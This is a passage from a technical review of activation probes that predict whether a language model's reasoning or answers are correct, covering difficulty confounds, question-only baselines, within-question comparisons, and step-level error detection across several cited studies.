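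On the first set of 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a predictor based on the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. That comparison doesn't account for difficulty. Kirin later found that prompt length and the number of rules the proof required alone gave an AUROC of 0.686.

Kirin then specified a new analysis in advance and generated 1,164 more questions, each needing three or four rule applications. The baseline now included six features of the question, such as the numbers of facts and rules. It also included which option was correct, because the activations carried that information and a model may get one option right more often than another.

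| Predictor on the second set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The activations added 0.053 to the baseline with question features (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). Kirin calls this borderline result unresolved. Whether the interval includes zero depends on how the software breaks ties when it divides the questions for cross-validation. Of 31 random ways of breaking ties, 16 gave an interval entirely above zero.

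Kirin got a more definite result by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question, so difficulty was identical within each pair. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), and the baseline did so in 52%. These pairs came from only 43 questions, but the probe's result was similar (71%) across all 237 pairs when Kirin scored each pair with a probe trained on other questions.

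The probe may have been detecting how soon an attempt would state its answer. In 185 of the 237 pairs (78%), the wrong attempt went on to state its answer before the correct one did. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 27 of the other 52 (52%). A rule that favoured the slower attempt would have been right for 78% of all pairs, more often than the probe, although nobody could apply that rule after 48 tokens. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so it needs repeating on new data.

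If the probe mostly detects quick answers, it should fail on tasks where they are about as reliable as slow ones. GSM8K seems to be such a task for this model, since timing barely separated right from wrong attempts. The probe ranked only 53% of 253 pairs correctly there, with an interval of 45% to 61%. On the logic task with a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval that also included chance.

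The activations may not have been necessary either, since the text already contained information that distinguished the attempts. A simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly.

Bulut and Kirin report different headline numbers, but their findings partly agree. On maths, both found little or no average signal within questions, and both found the clearest signal where wrong attempts were quick. The first 48 tokens are also a much larger part of an attempt on Kirin's logic task, which allowed at most 448 tokens. Running the logic task on an ordinary reasoning model, with enough attempts per question, would show whether the difference comes from the task or the model.

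### Probes of finished reasoning

A probe that reads a completed attempt has much more information to use, and difficulty explains its scores less well. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) trained a correctness probe on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters as the models solved hard maths problems. The probe was a small transformer that read activations from successive steps, so it could detect patterns that a linear probe would miss.

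The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The difference was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that the activations added information beyond those features.

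They also restarted the model from various points in its wrong attempts to see how often it could still reach the right answer. On some problems it almost never did, even from the beginning. A probe that simply read difficulty for this model should give wrong attempts on those problems its lowest scores, but the 8B model's probe gave about 80% of them a predicted correctness of at least 0.5. Among wrong attempts where the model could still reach the right answer from every point tested, only 47% scored that high.

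The errors the probe missed most often included those on problems the model could hardly ever solve. This is good evidence that the probe did not just measure difficulty, but it is worrying for anyone who wants to use such a probe. Perhaps the model gives the same wrong answer to each of these problems every time, with no sign of uncertainty.

### Labels that depend on length or on the answer

The way a researcher labels attempts and cuts them off can itself create a signal. In an early GSM8K test, Kirin limited the model to 224 tokens, and later checked the effect of that limit on 600 other problems. With 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could extract were correct. Many answers under the shorter limit were therefore labeled wrong because the model had run out of tokens.

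A limit on solution length makes the difficulty confound worse when unfinished attempts are labelled wrong, because problems with more steps usually need longer solutions. A probe that predicted only solution length would look like a correctness probe, and its apparent accuracy would depend on the chosen limit. The best fix is to raise the limit until almost all attempts finish, and to label the rest as unfinished instead of wrong.

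Another problem arises when the model states its answer before the point where the probe reads. Kirin originally cut each attempt at the line where the model gives its final answer. In an audit of 1,557 attempts at the logic questions, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning above that line 56% of the time. Such a probe may still be useful for checking answers, but a high score doesn't show that it can predict them.

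The original GSM8K test had a subtler version of this flaw. To keep the correct number out of the text, Kirin truncated each attempt at the number's first appearance, if that came before the final-answer line. The cut depended on the reference answer, which also determined the label. Correct attempts were more likely to contain the number and so to be cut short, and a probe could learn that difference without detecting the quality of the reasoning.

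Kirin fixed these problems by choosing the cut without using labels. It cut each attempt at 48 tokens, the longest length at which at least 75% of the training attempts had not yet stated an answer. A program then removed the attempts that had already stated an answer by that point. The program missed one answer format, which appeared in 15 attempts on the first set, but dropping those attempts made little difference.

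### Choosing a question-only baseline

Sampling many attempts takes a lot of compute, and a researcher who has only one per question can't compare attempts at the same question. They can instead build the best possible predictor from the question alone and test whether adding the probe improves its predictions. The result depends heavily on how good that predictor is.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) show in *No Answer Needed* that a model's activations can strongly predict whether its answer will be right. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer, and used difference-in-means to make the prediction. For comparison, they trained classifiers on embeddings of the question's text from a separate model. They trained both methods on questions from TriviaQA. The table gives the AUROCs of both for Llama 3.1 8B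 and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test questions | 8B, text | 8B, activations | 70B, text | 70B, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.826 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.663 | 0.732 | 0.672 | 0.880 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.630 | 0.722 | 0.583 | 0.708 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.528 | 0.858 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| GSM8K | 0.558 | 0.534 | 0.573 | 0.499 |

The text classifier did better than the activation probe on TriviaQA itself for five of the six models tested. On new kinds of factual questions and simple arithmetic, the activation probe usually did better, so it had probably learned something more general about which questions the model could answer. It reached 0.85 on the arithmetic questions without seeing an answer, so a correctness probe that reached the same score after reading the model's answer would be no more impressive.

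Neither method transferred from trivia to GSM8K. Difficulty may still be readable on multi-step problems, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got decent results when they trained and tested on the same dataset. A researcher should therefore train the baseline on the task being studied. A baseline trained on simple facts would be weak on multi-step problems and would make almost any correctness probe look good.

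*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes on the last prompt token with four baselines that used only features of the question. The strictest baseline included the question's subject and whether the question was well known, obscure or about events after the model's training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% of these three groups correctly, so the category alone was quite informative about whether the model would answer correctly.

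On this model, the correctness probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline across all the questions, and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones. But on PopQA, another set of factual questions, Kazei found a margin of 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. A larger Qwen model had a margin of only 5.8 points, so size doesn't seem to explain the gap. How much activations add to the question's text varies between models, so a result from one can't be assumed to hold for another.

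Even Llama's large margin doesn't show that the probe detected whether an answer was correct, because the model hadn't written one yet. The likelier explanation is that the activations contain better information than the text features about which facts this model has learned. Comparing a probe on the finished answer with one trained the same way on the question's last token would show whether the finished answer's probe detects anything beyond that knowledge.

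Kirin included this kind of baseline on the second set of logic questions. Adding the activation from the end of the prompt raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.681 to 0.709. Adding the activations from the first 48 tokens of the attempt then raised it to 0.758, a gain of 0.049 with an interval of 0.008 to 0.089. So the start of the attempt probably added information that the model's activations didn't contain beforehand.

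This control can be too strict when answers are short. If a model always chooses its most probable next token, the question fully determines the answer, and the activation at the question's last token may already encode it. A model asked which country Munich is in may encode "Germany" before it writes a word. A probe on a later token would then do little better than the baseline, even if both were detecting whether that answer was right.

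Combining a baseline with a probe can also fail if compression removes the baseline's information. Kirin at first compressed baseline features, such as an answer's length and token probabilities, together with 24,576 activation values before training the classifier. In an early test, the baseline features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined predictor was almost identical to the activation probe. Compressing only the activations and adding the baseline features afterwards avoids this.

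### Running a within-question comparison

To compare answers within each question, the researcher samples several answers to each question and keeps the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. All answers to a question must go in the same set, either training or test. The researcher computes the AUROC for each test question and averages the scores. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question aren't independent.

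Subtracting each question's average activation before training prevents the probe from learning differences between questions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses this method for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. The paper reports the score from the best layer but doesn't use a separate set of questions to choose that layer, which will inflate the result somewhat. Subtracting the average requires several attempts at each new question, so a probe trained this way may need adjusting before it can score a single answer.

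The main cost is the number of usable questions. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, k independent attempts include both outcomes with probability:

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model answers each question correctly with probability p = 0.95, four attempts will include both a right and a wrong answer on only 19% of questions. The real share is usually lower because failures cluster on a few hard questions. In Kirin's larger GSM8K test, only 93 of 2,000 problems produced usable pairs. More attempts help, but the comparison still excludes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so it can't test how the probe behaves on them.

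Averaging over pairs of right and wrong attempts gives more weight to questions with an even mix of the two. A question with five right and five wrong attempts produces 25 pairs, while one with nine right and one wrong produces 9. If a probe works only where errors are rare, it will look worse when every pair counts equally than when every question does. It's best to report both averages and the spread across questions.

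The researcher could study complexity by running this comparison separately for problems with one, two and three operations, using only those that the model solves in 30% to 70% of its attempts. Difficulty for the model would then be similar at every level while the number of steps changed. The one-operation problems in this group would be unusually hard, perhaps because they involve large numbers, so the results wouldn't describe typical problems. But a decline in within-question AUROC from one operation to three would be much better evidence that the number of steps affects the probe than a decline in the pooled score.

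Difficulty is not the only thing that can separate right from wrong answers, and each control leaves some explanations open.

| Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of true and false statements at each level | Difficulty as measured by those levels | Differences within a level, and how probable the text is |
| Baseline from the question's text | Difficulty visible in the wording or topic | Difficulty specific to the model |
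| Baseline from activations at the end of the question | Most of what a linear probe can recover before the answer | Whether the model had already worked out a short answer |
| Success rate of the model's other attempts | Nothing by itself, but it shows how high a difficulty score can go | What the probe actually uses |
| Within-question comparison | All differences between questions | Length, timing and style, and questions with only one outcome |
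| Classifier on the attempt's visible text | The claim that only activations contain the signal | Whether the probe and the classifier use the same cue |
| Cut chosen without labels, before any stated answer | Leaks from the answer or from where the text ends | Early signs of haste |
| Higher token limit, with unfinished attempts labelled separately | Labels that record running out of space | Real errors that are more common in long solutions |

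## Probing while the model writes out its reasoning

A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, turns one long inference into a series of short ones. To judge whether "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" is true, the model can write "37 + 15 = 52", then "12 − 8 = 4", then "52/4 = 13", and a researcher can probe each step.

Having the model write out its reasoning should suit truth probes, which do best on single steps. But the researcher has to decide what the probe should predict at each step.

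### Three targets that can disagree

A probe could predict whether the current step is right, whether the answer so far is right, or whether the final answer will be right. These labels can differ after an early error. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) gives a word problem that asks for the total of 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour. The correct total is 2,645, but Gemma 2 2B answered 2,745. If the extra 100 came from the first sum, the later additions could be correct even though the running total was wrong.

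| Step | Is this sum right? | Is the running total right? | Is the final answer right if the model stops at 2,745? | Is it right if the model rechecks and corrects itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 771 + 611 = 1,482 | no | no | no | yes |
| 1,482 + 505 = 1,987 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1,987 + 758 = 2,745 | yes | no | no | yes |

The second and third sums are valid given the numbers they start from, so a perfect step-level probe would score them as right. A researcher who graded the probe by whether the running total is correct would count it wrong on two of the three steps.

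The last two columns give opposite labels to identical text. Activations at these steps depend only on the text so far, so no probe can match both columns. At best, a probe can estimate how likely the model is to recover. A final-answer label also can't show which step was wrong, because every step in an attempt gets the same label.

### Detecting errors in single sums

Sun and colleagues probe individual steps, reading the activation at the equals sign just before the model writes the result. They began with isolated three-digit sums, which Gemma gets right 98.6% of the time. Nearly all of its errors include a wrong hundreds digit, so the probes predict only that digit.

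Sun and colleagues' basic detector uses one probe to predict the digit the model is about to write and another to predict the correct digit, and it flags an error if they disagree. Both probes were over 90% accurate in the late layers, on data that included many of the model's errors. The probes don't seem to do the addition themselves, because the digits of both operands were already decodable at layer 5, while the correct result became decodable only much later. Sun and colleagues conclude that the activation contains partial information about the correct sum that the model's output doesn't always reflect.

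Ordinary linear regression failed at every layer. It produces a single number that has to rise steadily from 0 to 9, but Gemma seems to represent the digits in a circle, with 9 next to 0. Two other probes worked about as well as a small neural network. One computes two weighted sums, treats them as coordinates and converts the resulting point's angle into a digit. The other is a logistic probe with separate weights for each digit.

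Sun and colleagues built five detectors from these parts. Most were over 90% accurate on isolated sums, where guessing would give 50%. None of the five uses a single linear direction for correctness, so their success doesn't show that the model has one. As with the counts in F4, the detector may be making a comparison that the model never makes.

The researchers then used word problems from GSM8K that need only addition, filled in new three-digit numbers, and told the model to write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on these steps were 80–90% accurate in the last layers. Detectors trained only on isolated sums were about 85% accurate on the same kind of step.

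The 85% result is more convincing because that detector was trained on isolated sums. Sun and colleagues used the first equation from each solution without errors and the first wrong equation from each of the others, which could come later in the solution. A detector trained on this data could do well partly by recognising later steps, but one trained on isolated sums couldn't have learned that cue. The equation format seems to matter, though, because the best detector was only 72% accurate when the model wrote its reasoning more freely.

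An accuracy of 85% can also produce mostly false alarms, because errors are rare. When Gemma wrote its equations in the required format, only 5.9% of them were wrong. At that error rate, if a detector is right on 85% of both correct and incorrect steps, only about 26% of the steps it flags will contain real errors. If false alarms were independent, it would flag at least one step in 39% of fully correct three-step solutions and in 80% of ten-step ones. Longer reasoning can therefore make a monitor less reliable even if the probe works equally well on every step.

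Even when a detector finds an error, the model may not be able to fix it. Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo 200 steps that one detector had flagged, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were correct. With the best prompt wording, the model fixed 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged.

### Do written steps restore the truth signal?

Poulis and colleagues' probe for single operations (A1) transferred poorly to longer calculations, while Sun and colleagues' detectors kept most of their accuracy when single sums appeared inside longer solutions. This fits the idea that writing out the steps turns an unfamiliar task into several familiar ones. But the two papers use different labels and operations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

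A direct test would have the model write out its working for each three-operation statement in A3. The researcher would apply the A1 probe to every equation in the working and take the lowest score for each statement. If these scores had a much higher AUROC than A3's own probe on the bare statements, the written steps would have helped.

Even then, the probe might be detecting agreement with the model's written working rather than truth. Once the model has written "52/4 = 13", checking a claimed answer of 13 only requires matching it to the text. If the model mistakenly writes "52/4 = 14", a probe that detects agreement would score a false claim of 14 as true. The test should therefore include false claims that agree with wrong working.

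### Probing intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it and try again, so one attempt can contain several complete answers. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probed these answers for correctness in six models, five of which were versions of Llama and Qwen fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The researchers split the reasoning into segments, starting a new one at each paragraph that contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract and grade each segment's answer. The probe's input was the last layer's activations at the segment's final token. The probe could be linear or a small neural network, and tuning often selected the linear one.

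The table gives AUROCs for the 8B Llama model. MATH contains harder problems than GSM8K, AIME is harder still, and KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on AIME scored 0.80 on AIME. The GSM8K probe therefore kept 63% of the above-chance signal on AIME and the MATH probe kept 87%, so training on harder problems seems to help. But the logic probe scored slightly higher on AIME than the AIME probe did, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths on AIME are mostly noise.

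Calibration transferred much worse. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the probability a probe gives and the share of answers that are correct. On AIME, it was 0.10 for the probe trained on AIME and between 0.25 and 0.31 for the other three. A threshold set on easier problems could therefore be badly wrong on AIME even where the probe ranks answers well.

These scores compare answers to different problems, so the probes may be detecting how hard a problem is rather than whether the answer is correct. Comparing right and wrong answers within the same attempt would rule that out. Researchers would also have to control for each answer's position, since a model that corrects itself tends to give its wrong answers first.

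Zhang and colleagues also probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no training in long reasoning, and the probe did much worse. They suggest that reasoning training strengthens the signal. However, each model wrote its own solutions, so the texts and the errors also differed. Running both models on the same text would be a fairer comparison.

Stopping the model once the probe gave an intermediate answer a high enough score cut the number of tokens by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. For early stopping, it may not matter much if the probe's score partly reflects the question's difficulty, because stopping early makes sense on easy questions.

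### Predicting the final answer

A probe can also make a prediction before the model has stated any answer. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be right. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a segment, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. Most intermediate answers from strong models are correct, so the early predictions may be little more accurate than always guessing "correct".

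Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, predict the answer at the end of the whole attempt. They run a small nonlinear probe at every token and treat its scores as a curve, called a probe trajectory. A second classifier uses features of the curve, such as its slope, its volatility and how often it crosses its average.

Across seven reasoning models, the probe's overall score had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. The features of the curve added 0.063 on average when the researchers held out one category of MATH problems at a time. But when they trained the second classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other, it gave no improvement for the five Qwen and Llama models.

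Two Gemma models did gain on GSM8K, by 0.24 and 0.57. Part of the gain may come from correcting a probe that ranks answers backwards. Reversing the scores turns an AUROC of 0.31 into 0.69, and the second classifier can learn to do this. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found the largest gains where the original probe was weakest, which fits this explanation.

The classifiers did almost as well with the first 5% of the reasoning as with all of it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that unstable reasoning shows up almost immediately. Question difficulty is a simpler explanation, because the features also cover the prompt, and Bulut found almost no signal that early when comparing responses to the same maths question.

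Predicting the final answer from errors in the steps also assumes that the steps affect the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by corrupting one step, deleting everything after it and measuring the margin by which the model preferred the correct answer to the best alternative. The score is the percentage of that margin lost, so a fall from 4 to 1 would score 75.

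On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both scored above 96. Gemma-2-9B was 99% accurate on a set of logic puzzles with its reasoning intact, but it scored −52.5 on them, which means that corrupting a step made it favour the correct answer more strongly. A step-level probe could correctly flag an error in such a chain without helping to predict the answer. The scores combine the effect of the wrong step with the effect of the missing later steps, so a control that deletes the same steps without corrupting anything would make them easier to interpret.

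Ye and colleagues also found that a model's activations can contain the right information without the model using it. In a bracket-matching task, a probe recovered the nesting depth from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, but Gemma got none of the answers right.

### Finding the step where an attempt fails

A model may still recover after its first wrong step. In the flour problem, for example, it could still catch its mistake after the first sum. Subhnil and colleagues therefore used the success rates of their restarts to find the step after which the model could no longer recover.

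Suppose the success rates from the start and after each of five steps are 60%, 50%, 0%, 30%, 0% and 0%. No continuation from the end of step 2 succeeded, but 30% of those from the end of step 3 did, so the attempt wasn't yet lost at step 2. By their definition it was lost at step 4, the first step where the success rate is 10% or lower and stays there for all later steps.

The correctness probe described earlier mostly missed these failures. In the 8B model, it assigned 81% of the attempts that became unrecoverable partway a predicted correctness of at least 0.5. When these attempts were paired with attempts that stayed recoverable throughout, the probe scored the unrecoverable attempt higher in 76% of pairs. A probe trained on the success rates of wrong attempts did so in only 40% of pairs, using the same activations. The training procedures also differed in other ways, but the results show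 that the ranking depends on how the probe is trained as well as on the activations.

Locating the step was harder. It usually came late, at a median of 70% of the way through an attempt in the 4B model and 75% in the 8B model. A simple rule could therefore place the step at a fixed fraction of the attempt's length. On 2,289 held-out attempts by the 4B model, this rule came within two steps of the right one 46.9% of the time. A probe trained to locate the step averaged 46.3% and didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes improved the result by 2.6 percentage points under one training setup, but gave no clear improvement under another. In the 8B model, the only probe tested scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

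This is a fairly weak test of what the activations contain. The labels came from 4 to 16 restarts at roughly every second step, so many could be off by a few steps. Restarts were limited to 4,096 tokens, while the original attempts had about 16,000, so some points may look hopeless only because the model ran out of tokens. For about half the attempts, the activation used for the last step came from an earlier step. The experiment is worth repeating with more restarts and correctly placed activations before giving up on localisation.

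### Inserted errors and the model's own

Inserting an error into a solution is easier than waiting for a model to make one, and the researcher then knows exactly where the error is. Goel and colleagues used this method to build a set of 1,400 solutions to 500 problems, of which 500 are correct, 500 have an error in the first step, 250 in the second and 150 in the third. They trained and tested their probes only on errors in the first step, so the results don't show whether errors are harder to detect in longer problems or in later steps.

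The probes detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models, including Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode. They scored at least 0.91 on types of error left out of training. But they performed at chance, between 0.47 and 0.53, when predicting whether an error would change the model's final answer from right to wrong.

Goel and colleagues call this a gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs, but the test of failure prediction is weak. The probes had learned to separate corrupted text from clean text, and every item in this test was corrupted. A probe trained on the outcome might have done better. The sample also seems small. Goel and colleagues mention 258 outputs per model across three conditions, which implies 86 problems, and the models without reasoning mode solved only 23–31% of them when there was no error. At most about 27 errors could have turned a correct answer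 into a wrong one, so the AUROC would have a 95% interval of at least ±0.13.

The detection result has a problem too, because much of the detection may come from telltale digits and units. When Goel and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the prompt, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on the embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. The model has computed nothing at that point, so the probe could only have used which tokens were present. At the final token, the AUROC rose from 0.5 to about 0.9 after a single layer, as it would if that layer had simply passed those cues forward. The later layers added some information.

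The probes may also detect that the inserted text is unlikely. Goel and colleagues compared the probes with measures of the model's uncertainty, such as entropy, which did much worse. But they measured uncertainty on the text the model wrote after the error. The log-probability of the inserted answer would be a better baseline.

They also tried three ways of responding when a probe detected an error. These are the results for 65 corrupted problems with Qwen2.5-3B.

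| Response | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several continuations and keep the one the probe scores as least error-like | 4 | 1 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, sampling several continuations fixed four answers and broke none. This is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show that the method is safe. Regenerating the step cut the share of problems where the probe raised an alarm from 96–100% to 32–39%, with no matching gain in accuracy. That is less surprising because the models could solve few of the problems even without an inserted error.

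Inserted errors may also look different from a model's own. One of the five kinds of error that Goel and colleagues inserted adds 1 to the correct result, which always changes the last digit. When Sun and colleagues ran Gemma on about 320,000 sums, only 16% of its errors had a wrong last digit. A probe that catches off-by-one errors could therefore miss most of the mistakes a model like Gemma makes.

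Research on code provides more direct evidence of this problem. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, inserted small bugs into correct programs, such as changing a plus sign to a minus. They hoped that pairs differing only in the bug would give a cleaner signal, but the pairs did not. On one benchmark, a direction trained on them separated correct programs from buggy ones with high accuracy but didn't transfer to picking the correct program from several candidates in the benchmark. Whole programs aren't reasoning steps, but a step-level probe trained on inserted errors could easily fail in the same way.

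A researcher could test what a step-level probe detects by keeping the question in the flour problem the same and varying the first result and the second step.

| Result of step 1 | Step 2 | What differs from an ordinary correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,382 | 1,382 + 505 = 1,887 | Nothing |
| 1,482 | 1,482 + 505 = 1,987 | The error is in step 1, and step 2 is valid given that error |
| 1,382 | 1,482 + 505 = 1,987 | Step 2 miscopies the result of step 1 |
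| 1,382 | 1,382 + 505 = 1,987 | The sum in step 2 is wrong |
| 1,382 | 505 added to 1,382 makes 1,887 | Only the wording |

Step 2 is identical in the second and third rows, and the running total is equally wrong in both. A probe that scores step 2 lower in the third row is therefore probably responding to the conflict with the earlier text. A low score in the last row would mean that the probe reacts to unusual wording. A probe that only checks sums should give a low score in the fourth row alone. The researcher should then repeat the test with wrong steps from the model's own attempts, because those are the errors the probe will have to catch.
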